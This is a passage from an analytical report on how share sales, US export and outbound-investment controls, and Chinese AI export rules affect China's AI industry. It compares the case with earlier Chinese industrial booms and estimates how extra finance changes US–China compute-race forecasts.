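Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and it quoted an export lawyer who thought some of the training may have happened in data centres abroad. BIS (2026) said its November rule would stop companies from getting around the controls this way.

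The US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. This equals roughly 760 H100s, which is tiny compared with the clusters used for large training runs. Data centres linked by a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's compute among them. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future restrictions.

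The investment bank Jefferies expects the new rules to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. If a tenth of that spending moved to Chinese chips, it would amount to about 30 to 42 billion yuan, more than the combined revenue of Cambricon and Hygon in the first nine months of 2026. Factories could not make that many extra accelerators in a year, so much of the money would go into higher prices. This would help chip designers with secure foundry capacity and hurt the model developers that buy from them.

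The rule also affects how Zhipu and MiniMax spend the money they raise from share sales. The listing rules let them buy foreign chips with it, but without cheap access to Nvidia's chips abroad, they have fewer alternatives to Chinese ones. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint, quoted by The News International, expects the rule to hurt start-ups like these more than Alibaba and Tencent, and to hurt training more than everyday use.

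The same rule makes it harder for chip designers to get their chips made. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre processor, and BIS has left them fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its parent company has its headquarters. A Chinese designer that hoped to return to a foreign foundry now has less chance of doing so, which means its investors are backing a company that gains customers from the rule but loses suppliers.

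### What Americans may invest in

Since January 2025, American rules on outbound investment, which grew out of President Biden's 2023 order, have prohibited some investments in Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies and required American investors to notify the Treasury of others. Companies in Hong Kong and Macau count as Chinese.

Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025, in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed new regulations to carry out the act. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) and Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) describe the main changes:

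| Target of the investment | Rules since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of AI systems | Banned if the system has certain uses or exceeds a limit on training compute; notification for some others | Banned for any AI system |
| Chip companies | Banned for some activities, notification for others | Ban extends to HBM, parts for older lithography machines and optical components for data centres; notification for every other chip |
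| Companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | The list has no special effect | Any deal that needs notification becomes a banned one |

The proposal also adds biotechnology. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

The flat ban on AI would spare investors the difficult task of finding out how much compute a start-up used to train its model, which the current regulations require. Rhodium Group explains that the Treasury dropped the compute limits because the technology moves too fast for one number to identify advanced models. But the ban would be very broad, since the proposed definition would include delivery robots and customer-service software along with frontier models.

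The Treasury also wants its rules to cover Chinese companies that move abroad. In 2025 it struggled to justify a review of the American firm Benchmark's investment in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved its registered home to Singapore. Under the proposal, a company would count as Chinese if its main business is in China, wherever its headquarters are, or if a Chinese person can direct its management. American executives at foreign funds would have to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct.

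The proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). Under the rule, an American venture fund could not buy a stake in an unlisted Chinese model developer such as StepFun, but an American pension fund could buy Zhipu's shares in Hong Kong.

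The sensible reason for the difference is that a pension fund that buys Zhipu shares from another investor gives the company no cash, advice or introductions. But the purchase helps support the price at which Zhipu next sells a block of new shares, and such sales have raised far more than its IPO did. The exemption is harder to defend when an investor buys new shares directly from the company, because that money pays for research.

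The exemption probably also makes a Hong Kong listing more attractive, because most American funds can buy shares in a Chinese AI company only after it goes public. Redemption clauses already push founders to list early, and the American ban on private stakes adds to the pressure.

Very little American money seems to have passed through the programme so far. The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in about 21 months, or around five a month, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). This count leaves out deals that investors dropped because of a ban, so it does not measure how much investment the rules deterred. But American venture capital had mostly left before the rules began, which suggests that the new ban will mainly keep investors from coming back.

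### What a blacklisting costs

A company on the Entity List can still sell shares. The US government added Moore Threads and Biren in October 2023 and Zhipu in January 2025, and all three later went public. The listing hurt them by limiting what suppliers could sell them. A company has to describe that damage in its prospectus, but it can also present itself as one that the US government considers important, which may appeal to the small investors who already buy shares in companies that Beijing supports.

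Other lists do restrict investors. A 2021 presidential order barred Americans from buying the listed shares of certain companies, including SMIC, that the United States linked to China's military or surveillance industries. This ban is much stricter than the outbound programme, because it covers ordinary trading on an exchange. It did not leave SMIC short of capital, because the foundry had held its large share sale in Shanghai the year before.

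The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 defence law, had mostly affected suppliers of the American military. The Treasury's proposal would make it affect venture investors too. A company that makes ordinary chips, or tests and packages them, could take American money after a notification, but not if it or any affiliate appeared on the list. A cautious fund would therefore have to check the whole corporate group and would probably avoid large state-linked groups.

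In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule for a year that November, and in November 2026 it prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027 (BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026)). If the rule returns, a subsidiary that is not itself on the list could immediately lose its American suppliers. Investors have to guess when that might happen, and a two-month extension gives them little basis for pricing an investment that a chip company may need for ten years.

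### Would closed markets do more than closed wallets?

Leia Wang doubts that restrictions on funding will change much. She argues that China already supplies its AI companies with plenty of money, so removing American money slows them only slightly. State funding draws many companies into the same business, they compete until prices collapse, and the survivors look for customers abroad. She writes that price competition cut the cost of using Chinese models by more than 90%. In February 2026, Chinese models processed more text than American ones on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Wang therefore thinks governments that want to influence Chinese AI should limit access to their own markets.

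Her claim about the money is well supported, since dollar funds had almost disappeared from Chinese venture capital before the new ban, and DeepSeek could set the terms for its investors.

Her remedy fits some companies much better than others. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, so foreign governments could hurt it badly. The makers of optical parts for American data centres are even more exposed, and their shares fell much further than the STAR 50 as Washington moved towards banning their products. Their fall also suggests that closing a market cuts off capital, because investors pay less for a company that has lost its customers.

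Closing foreign markets would do little to Chinese chip designers, however, because they sell nearly all their accelerators at home, where demand exceeds supply. The surplus Wang describes is in models and in some data centres, many of which ran at only 20 to 30% of capacity, not in advanced chips. Foreign governments would also struggle to stop people from downloading free Chinese models, which accounted for roughly 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in March 2026. A proposal in Washington to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models would be a mild step in the direction she recommends.

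The strongest reply to Wang is that American investors provide more than money. The 2023 order used the term "intangible benefits", and Wang herself lists these in a footnote, including standing, managerial help, networks of talent and investors, and easier access to further financing. State funds are probably a poor substitute for some of these, and Beraja and colleagues' data suggest that private investors also choose more productive companies. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tough policies on China, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up the development of military capabilities as surely as technology transfer does.

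Both arguments can be right if the rules are judged by different standards. The outbound programme came too late and is too small to deprive Chinese AI of cash. But it probably does keep experienced American investors from advising young Chinese chip and AI companies, with little harm to the United States. It does not affect the shortage of memory and advanced wafers.

### Beijing's limits on AI exports

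On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries also proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

China's draft ban on technology exports would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents for uses such as defence. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities, could face restrictions. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, names Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models above that size. The draft would also restrict some technologies for designing AI processors and memory chips.

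For listed companies, the exemptions matter most. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, and the controls would not cover technology already published as open source (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). The restrictions would apply when a company hands over the model itself or installs it on servers overseas. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers could therefore keep its foreign customers, but one that wants to license a very large model to a foreign bank may need permission.

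This outcome is milder than investors had reason to fear. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Such limits would have threatened most of MiniMax's revenue.

The two ministries required companies to register certain overseas technology transfers from the day they published the draft. Within a week, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account also said AI companies could continue their commercial plans "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

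Registration probably also helps MiniMax's plan to list in Shanghai, because Guideline No. 10 requires applicants with foreign business to comply with the rules on technology exports. But registration also gives officials another chance to delay a company, in addition to the chatbot review and the exchange's informal filter. If a developer's next model passes 2 trillion parameters, the commerce ministry may also decide how the company can earn money abroad, and shareholders will have to value the company before they know that decision.

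## Did this way of financing work in earlier industries?

China can end up with a strong AI industry even if investors lose a great deal of money on its AI companies. Wang compares the boom to a Chinese children's game, "beat the drum, pass the flower", in which whoever holds the flower when the drumming stops loses. Each investor tries to sell an overpriced company to the next before the boom ends. She thinks Beijing can tolerate the losses because it built its electric vehicle and solar industries through similar booms.

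### Electric cars

About 500 electric vehicle ventures started in China between 2015 and 2019, by Wang's count, helped by subsidies, tax breaks and easy production licences. Roughly 400 closed after the subsidies began to shrink. Other sources report fewer failures. The Star's *China EV industry under stress* (2023) reported that more than half of the 500 makers registered in 2019 had collapsed, and *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, still found 200 producers a year later. One of the failed companies, Byton, founded by former BMW managers, stopped production before delivering a car, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China's Electric Vehicle Bubble Is Starting to Deflate*.

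The electric carmakers that survived dominate the world market. China made nearly 75% of the almost 22 million electric cars built in 2025 and doubled its exports to more than 2.5 million, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026*. BYD, the largest Chinese maker, sold 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla that year. Mazzocco (2023), a CSIS researcher, told a US congressional commission that China's electric vehicle programme was one of the country's most successful recent industrial policies.

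But the industry earns little. Chinese car companies' profits fell by 20% in the first half of 2026 and were 3.8% of revenue, according to the Economic Observer's *汽车大战* (2026). Sales of battery and plug-in hybrid vehicles rose by 7.3%, but only because exports more than doubled to 2.36 million. These figures imply that sales inside China fell by about 13%.

The price war probably explains only part of China's low costs. The IEA's *What Next for the Global Car Industry* (2025) found that battery cars cost over 30% less to make in China than in advanced economies. But the gap for conventional cars is similar, so Chinese carmakers would have had low costs even without 500 start-ups.

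Most of the state's money for electric cars also differed from the money now going into AI because carmakers benefited only when someone bought their cars. CSIS estimates that government support totalled $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023, mostly through rebates for buyers and an exemption from sales tax. The figure is uncertain, since using the tax authority's own data would halve the estimate for 2023. A guidance fund or an IPO gives a company money before anyone has bought its product, which makes it easier to fund a product that nobody wants.

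Local governments bought shares in carmakers, sometimes with very bad results, as with Neta. Yichun, a city in Jiangxi with no car industry, offered the company a government-built factory, ten years without rent and 20,000 yuan for every car it sold locally, according to Chinascope's *China's "Race to the Bottom"* (2026), which summarises a Taiwanese report on an exposé by Chinese state television. Neta's parent lost more than 18.3 billion yuan from 2021 to 2023, according to its prospectus for a Hong Kong listing, cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese EV Maker Hozon Auto Goes Into Bankruptcy Review*. That was over 80,000 yuan for each car sold.

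The Chinese electric-car maker Neta's last funding round fell through in February 2025. It would have valued the company at 6 billion yuan, down from 42.3 billion two years earlier, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese EV Maker Neta on Brink of Collapse* (2025). Neta asked its suppliers to accept shares for 70% of what it owed them. The cities of Yichun, Nanning and Tongxiang had invested more than 8 billion yuan of state capital in Neta, and Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that most of it was at risk in the bankruptcy.

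Neta never completed its listing, so the cities and suppliers kept the losses. If it had gone public in time, they could have passed some of those losses on to small investors. That is easier on a market open to loss-making companies, as the STAR Market has been since 2025.

### Solar panels

The solar industry has gone through two such cycles. In the first, Chinese makers borrowed heavily and exported 90% of their output. When European governments cut their solar subsidies and the United States imposed duties, hundreds of firms stopped operating, and two of the largest, Suntech and LDK, collapsed in 2013. Beijing rescued the rest by setting high targets for installing panels at home, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*.

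The second cycle followed China's 2020 pledge to cut carbon emissions. Local governments competed to offer solar manufacturers land, tax breaks and finance, and by 2024 the world's factories could make more than twice as many panels as customers installed. Panel prices halved in 2023 and fell another 25% in 2024. The price of polysilicon, the raw material, fell from 230,000 yuan a tonne to about 39,000. The five largest makers cut their workforce by more than 30% in 2024, and over 40 smaller firms went bankrupt, were sold or left the industry.

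Listed solar companies probably lost more than 50 billion yuan in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's Solar Industry Enters Painful Reset* (2026). They tried to coordinate production cuts, but regulators stopped them on antitrust grounds. The worst may have passed, since TaiyangNews' *China's Solar PV Manufacturing Faces Demand, Pricing Reset In 2025* reported that polysilicon prices rose 38.9% between January and November 2025 and that manufacturers' losses were shrinking.

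Shareholders' losses did not weaken China's position in solar manufacturing. In 2024 China produced 86% of the world's panels and more than 90% of the polysilicon, wafers and cells used to make them. Its companies also improved the product while losing money, raising the average efficiency of mass-produced cells from 21.8% in 2018 to 25.4% in 2024. Foreign rivals suffered more. Meyer Burger, a Swiss firm that once sold solar manufacturing equipment to Chinese companies, switched to making panels and filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

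Solar is the best case for the view that overinvestment is useful. Buyers everywhere got cheap panels, and failed firms left behind trained engineers and a network of suppliers that survivors could use. The returns to the investors who funded the industry don't include these benefits. A government that values the industry more than the return on its shares could reasonably do the same again.

### The chip industry's own record

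The chip industry is a closer precedent than cars or solar panels. The state has financed it through shares since launching the Big Fund in 2014, with more mixed results.

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor, or HSMC, started in 2017 with a plan to invest 128 billion yuan and make chips at 14 nanometres and then 7. Its founders had little chipmaking experience, but a Wuhan district government became a shareholder, and the company hired a former head of research at TSMC as its chief executive. By 2020 it had run out of money and had pledged an ASML lithography machine to a local bank as security for a loan. The district took over the project that year, but HSMC never produced a commercial chip, and the district dismissed the staff in early 2021.

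Tsinghua Unigroup, a company under Tsinghua University, failed on a larger scale. It borrowed to buy chip companies in China and abroad, owed about 200 billion yuan by 2020, and defaulted on a 1.3 billion yuan bond that November. In 2022 a state-backed consortium took it over in a 60 billion yuan rescue. A court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence in 2025 for embezzlement and other crimes.

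The Big Fund's managers came under investigation in the same summer as Zhao. They included Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, who had run the firm that managed its investments. Beijing kept the fund under new managers, and it raised its largest round two years later.

Unigroup had also founded the memory maker YMTC in 2016, together with the Big Fund and investors from Hubei. YMTC kept developing new generations of flash memory through its parent's bankruptcy, and by 2026 it was highly profitable. Hefei's investment in CXMT did even better. At the close of CXMT's first day of trading, the city's stake was worth about 1.2 trillion yuan, about 150 times what the three cities had put into Neta. The stake would still be very valuable if the shares lost most of that value.

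Hefei also bought 17% of the core business of the carmaker NIO for 5 billion yuan in 2020, and sold most of its stake in 2022. The city's record is a fair argument for letting cities invest, because one success on the scale of CXMT can outweigh dozens of failures. But Hefei's gains don't cover Yichun's losses, so the country may gain overall while a poorer city is left with an empty factory. An official in that city can't know beforehand whether it will end up like Hefei or Yichun.

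The chip industry's two clearest successes both make memory, a standard product sold by the billion. In their early years, the two companies could buy most of their machines from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. HSMC tried to make advanced processors, a field in which SMIC, with far more experience, still trails TSMC by years. If the AI boom follows the chip industry's record, it is more likely to produce a strong HBM supplier than a foundry that can match TSMC.

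### A hundred models and half-empty data centres

China's AI industry is already crowded, as its car and solar panel industries were before their shakeouts. After ChatGPT's release, Chinese companies launched so many similar products that the press called the competition the "Hundred Model War". By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, called the contest "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power".

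Wang emphasises that people used the models far more as competition drove prices down. Models on China's public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024. The price war surely helped, but prices also fell quickly outside China as chips and software improved, so some of the growth would have happened with far fewer competitors.

About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in the past two years. That is about 6% of the 1.4 million firms that Beraja and colleagues counted as AI companies, if the two counts use roughly the same definition, and many of those that closed were probably tiny. Some investors cite the closures as a sign of a bubble, but they are less alarming as a share of the total.

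The data centres look more like solar factories. A national plan was supposed to move computing to western provinces, where power is cheap, but local governments and companies proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside those provinces. Many centres then stood mostly idle, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Meanwhile, DeepSeek could not buy enough compute. This would make sense if the idle centres' chips were too old, too few or too badly connected to train a large model, which seems likely where a city built a centre mainly to show progress.

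### Where the comparison breaks down

In their early years, solar makers could buy complete production lines from Europe and the United States. Chinese carmakers learned from joint ventures with foreign companies, and CSIS notes that electric motors made cars much easier to design than combustion engines did. Companies with funding could therefore buy a working factory, which became cheaper to run with practice. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit costs by 20%, five doublings bring them down to about a third of their starting level (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A price war speeds this up because low prices increase demand, which lets factories produce more.

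SMIC also learns from the wafers it makes, but without ASML's best machines it still needs extra printing steps, which practice can only make more reliable. Output also grows too slowly for costs to fall as they did in solar. DiPippo and colleagues make a similar distinction. In industries where China already leads, Chinese products are usually cheaper, but in advanced chips, aircraft engines and specialised software, replacing imports still means accepting worse performance or paying more.

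Duplication is also more wasteful when chips are scarce. Unnecessary solar factories waste capital, which China has plenty of, but unnecessary AI labs use up accelerators that a good lab could have had. If 130 Chinese developers equally shared 200,000 accelerators for training, each would get about 1,500, less than a fifth of what China Telecom used for its Xing model. If only five developers shared them, each would get 40,000. In practice, the best-funded labs get far more than an equal share, and small labs often adapt someone else's model and need few chips, so the real waste is smaller than this example suggests.

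AI models also lose their value faster than factories do. When a carmaker fails, a competitor can buy the plant and make other cars in it. A failed AI lab leaves behind engineers, some published methods, and a model that newer ones will probably overtake within a year. The difference is one of degree, because factories can lose value quickly too. The newest type of solar cell went from 8% to 70% of the market in three years, which left many production lines for the older type with little use. Car plants aren't always reused either, and Neta's factory in Yichun has found no new tenant.

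The free release of Chinese models reduces the loss when a company goes bankrupt, because an open model stays available and others can build on it. Some of its value goes to competitors and users, as it did with cheap solar panels. But a free model earns nothing for the shareholders who paid to train it.

DeepSeek's success is hard to credit to state money or the stock market. A hedge fund's profits paid for the growth of China's best-known lab, which took no outside investment until June 2026. DeepSeek may have benefited from engineers, universities and cheap suppliers that state policy helped to create, but it did not grow through the financing system described here.

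### How much credit does the policy deserve?

Wang and RAND's researchers agree on most of the facts. Wang calls the system largely inefficient at earning returns but "remarkably effective" at industrialising a technology. At RAND, DiPippo and colleagues conclude that policy made a meaningful but uneven contribution to China's technological rise. They find the case strongest in industries such as batteries, solar panels and drones, where companies need a lot of capital and improve by producing more.

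They are more cautious than Wang about cause and effect. Beijing often increases support for industries that are already doing well, so their later success may owe less to the policy than it seems. Wang's argument rests mainly on electric vehicles and solar panels, which are widely discussed because they succeeded. A fair test would include every industry Beijing has favoured, and in several of them, including advanced chips, China is still behind after decades of support.

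The studies that DiPippo and colleagues review also suggest that industrial policy has a high economic cost. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 that resource misallocation linked to industrial policy had lowered China's GDP by up to 2%. A study for the US National Bureau of Economic Research found that more productive firms were less likely to get subsidies, and that subsidized firms often hired more people without becoming more productive. In 2026 the OECD found that subsidies accounted for about 60% of the market share that expanding Chinese firms had gained, compared with 22% for expanding firms worldwide. It found no significant gain in productivity or profit.

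The OECD's finding supports both readings. Subsidies won markets, as Wang argues, but they didn't make the companies better businesses. Whether that counts as success depends on whether Beijing wants market share or wealth, and for AI chips it mostly wants security of supply. By that standard, a domestic HBM supplier would be worth having even if it lost money, but an unused data centre or another chatbot in a crowded market would not.

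Beijing now treats the waste as a problem. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 orders officials to eliminate "involution", its term for competition that exhausts everyone without improving anything. The planning agency has tightened approval for new data centres and told local governments not to copy each other's projects. DiPippo and colleagues worry that the campaign could backfire, because the duplicated investment and price wars also gave Chinese firms their speed and low costs.

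That worry applies less to AI chips than to solar panels, because fifteen designers competing for the same wafers cannot lower one another's costs by producing more. Concentrating wafers and accelerators on fewer companies would probably raise China's output of useful compute. But someone would have to choose the companies and might choose badly, as officials in the same system did when they backed HSMC and Neta.

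## How should forecasts of the US–China AI race change?

Most forecasters of the US–China AI race estimate how many accelerators China can make, smuggle or legally import, and assume that Chinese companies can raise the money to buy them. This assumption does little harm to forecasts for 2027 but is riskier for 2030, when factories that the boom helped to fund could be making chips.

### What the AI 2027 authors expected

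The best-known forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027 while China trails the United States by three to six months. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told TIME that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress", and its argument about China rests mainly on compute.

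*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. China's share would stay at 12 to 13%, as smuggling and domestic production roughly made up for export controls. But its government would pool the country's chips, raising the compute China devoted to the most advanced AI from 2 or 3% of the world's total to 12%, against 15 to 20% for the leading American company.

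Many readers thought the scenario underrated China. The group replied in *Why America Wins*, which gives the United States about 75% of advanced AI chips and China 15%. The paper represents Chinese finance with two fixed numbers. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and compute cost them around 60% more than it would have without sanctions. The group did not consider whether a stock market boom could narrow the spending gap. It expected Chinese-made chips to arrive in significant numbers by the early 2030s, too late for 2027, or by the late 2030s if Washington enforced its controls strictly.

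The AI Futures Project has since revised some of these figures. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, the project now puts the US share of world compute at 87% in 2026 and China's at 11%, moving to 84% and almost 16% by the end of the decade. The United States would go from having about eight times as much compute as China to about five times as much.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that point, a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. An earlier date makes investment in chip factories matter less, because a factory funded in the summer of 2026 would probably add no compute before the spring of 2030. If the race depends on what happens in 2028, most of the manufacturing capacity the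 boom paid for will come too late. If the automated coder arrives five years later than Kokotajlo's median date, that capacity could matter a lot.

### How much compute does China have to start with?

Estimates of China's current share of world compute range from 5% to 15%, and much of the difference comes from what they include. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI put at 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's total. Including them raises China's share to about 8%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026, based on customs records, that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

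China's share rises to 11.5% when compute is measured in gigawatts instead of calculations, according to Europe 2031, probably because China's chips need more electricity for the same work. The smuggling estimate is the least certain part, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The gap between those two figures is larger than Huawei's entire expected output for 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot track China's compute properly unless it makes suppliers identify their customers.

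Projections of growth disagree even more. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that China's AI capacity will rise from 1,037 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second) at the end of 2025 to 2,782 in 2028, or about 39% a year. If the world's stock kept growing at Dean's rate of 2.25 times a year, China's share would fall by three-quarters over those three years. IDC's starting figure equals only about a million H100s, half of what Epoch AI's smuggling study implies for China, so IDC is probably missing a good deal of compute.

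### Forecasts of Chinese chip output

In Epoch AI's September 2026 forecast, which is the most detailed, Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese memory, Huawei's 2028 output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in computing speed. In memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models than for training them, it would be 3.2%, up from 1.4% in 2026.

McGuire reached a similar conclusion in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations piece opposing a December 2025 plan to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. He treats access to American chips as the most important variable. So does Anthropic, which described two scenarios for 2028 that differ mainly in whether the United States protects its lead in compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter controls, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

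Optimistic forecasts for Chinese chips often don't show whether China is catching up with the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* is one example. Chinese designers could win 90% of the market while China fell further behind, because Beijing and Washington between them can keep Nvidia out. Analysts at Bernstein, cited by Wccftech, expect China's output of AI chips to far exceed domestic demand. That surplus would be more impressive than a high market share, but DeepSeek still could not buy the compute it needed in October.

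The strongest bullish argument for China is about high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China one generation behind, with CXMT shipping memory equivalent to HBM3E in 2026 and planning the next generation for 2027. A downturn in the memory market in 2028 would then give China a chance to catch up. Epoch AI puts the gap at two generations, and Downing found no Chinese manufacturer making HBM in volume as late as November 2026. Futurum may be right about the technology but too early in expecting large quantities. If CXMT does supply HBM in volume, accelerator production should rise quickly, since SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC's factories could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else.

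Older forecasts suggest how wrong these could be. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends, many of them with foreign parts. Dean expected world production of 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI now expects 23 million from Nvidia alone, and its *AI chips* adds 2 million from Google's TPUs in a single quarter. Both countries have exceeded the forecasts, so the gap between them has changed less than either one's output.

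### What finance can change, and how soon

A forecast of China's compute needs at least six inputs. Share sales affect them very unequally.

| Variable | Can share sales change it? | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for model developers | Yes, directly | Days to raise the money, months to buy or rent compute |
| Advanced wafers | A little, but missing machines matter more | Three to five years for a new line |
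| High-bandwidth memory | Yes, through CXMT and its suppliers | Probably one to two years to convert a line, then five months to a finished accelerator |
| Power | Hardly, since the state builds the grid | Years, but China has capacity to spare |
| Permitted imports | No, since Washington and Beijing decide | Weeks |
| Efficiency of chips and models | Yes, by paying for engineers and experiments | Months for software, a year or more for a new chip |

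Funding for model developers changes fastest, and forecasters can easily miss the change. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese AI labs, especially start-ups, lacked compute because of export controls and limited capital. Within seven months DeepSeek had raised more than 150 billion yuan and Zhipu more than 60 billion, so his point about capital no longer applied to those two companies. It still applies to MiniMax and many smaller labs. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, by Epoch AI's estimate, so most of them will need investors for years.

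David Fishman, an energy analyst, told Fortune (2026) that China's reserve margin, its generating capacity beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80%. This spare power does not help while chips are scarce, but if China gets enough chips in the 2030s, it could plug them in faster than the United States could. The AI Futures Project agrees that a later race would favour China.

The main unknown for wafers is when China will have better lithography machines. The AI Futures Project published a separate forecast of this in June 2026. Money helps the toolmakers, but nobody can reliably estimate how many months a billion yuan saves them.

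Chinese companies can spend money on good engineers to improve efficiency, but researchers need compute to test their ideas. In the AI Futures Project's model, multiplying the number of top researchers by 1,000 speeds up progress only 25-fold. A lab that spends its IPO money on salaries will soon need more chips as well.

### From yuan to weeks of lead

An invented example shows how to turn extra finance into time. Suppose American compute is ten times China's and triples every year. The United States then had China's present amount of compute about 25 months ago. Suppose also that domestic chips provide half of Chinese compute, and that easier finance raises domestic accelerator output by 30%. Chinese compute becomes 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 = 1.15 times what it would have been, and the ratio falls from 10 to 8.7. China's lag shortens to a little under 24 months, a gain of between six and seven weeks.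 In general:

weeks gained = 52 × ln(1 + domestic share × rise in output) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of US compute)

The tenfold starting ratio cancels out of the calculation, so people who disagree about China's share of world compute can still agree on how much time extra finance would gain. The growth rate of compute matters more. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of new chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and at that rate the gain would be eight weeks. Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4 times a year, which would reduce the gain to six weeks.

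The example overstates the effect of finance because it applies the 30% to every domestic chip in use, while new money can raise only future output. If half of China's domestic chips were made before the new money arrived, the gain falls to about three and a half weeks.

A lag in compute also overstates the lag in models. Chan puts Chinese models several months behind American ones, far less than the 25-month lag in compute. According to The Next Web (2026), a Stanford report found that the United States had 23 times as much private AI investment as China but led by less than three percentage points in model performance. Private investment excludes much of China's state funding and the platforms' own spending, but the mismatch is still large. Ideas spread between labs, and Chinese developers do a lot with few chips. If a six-month lag in models shrank in the same proportion as the compute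 lag in the example, China would gain about eleven days.

The money actually raised in the boom gives a similar estimate. Huawei's Horinger data centre cost $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about $79,000 each. At that price, the $26 billion (171 billion yuan) from a year of share sales and convertible bonds would buy about 330,000 H100-equivalents, if enough chips were available. That would have added a sixth to the compute China had at the end of 2025, which the formula equates to about seven weeks. But only about 48 billion yuan seems likely to go on compute soon. That would be worth about two weeks, and less if developers spend it renting machines that already exist.

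Chinese companies also get less compute for their money than American companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, cost $35 billion and has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 per unit. Horinger costs 58% more per unit. That is close to the 60% penalty the AI Futures Project had estimated for Chinese companies, though the match is partly luck because both figures are rough. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028 at a total cost of $13.3 billion, so the additional compute would cost even more, about $115,000 per unit. One likely reason is that Huawei will have to replace chips containing foreign parts with weaker Chinese-made ones. If so, greater independence would make compute more expensive for China, at least for a while.

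### When the effect is large

Changing one assumption at a time in the invented example gives these results:

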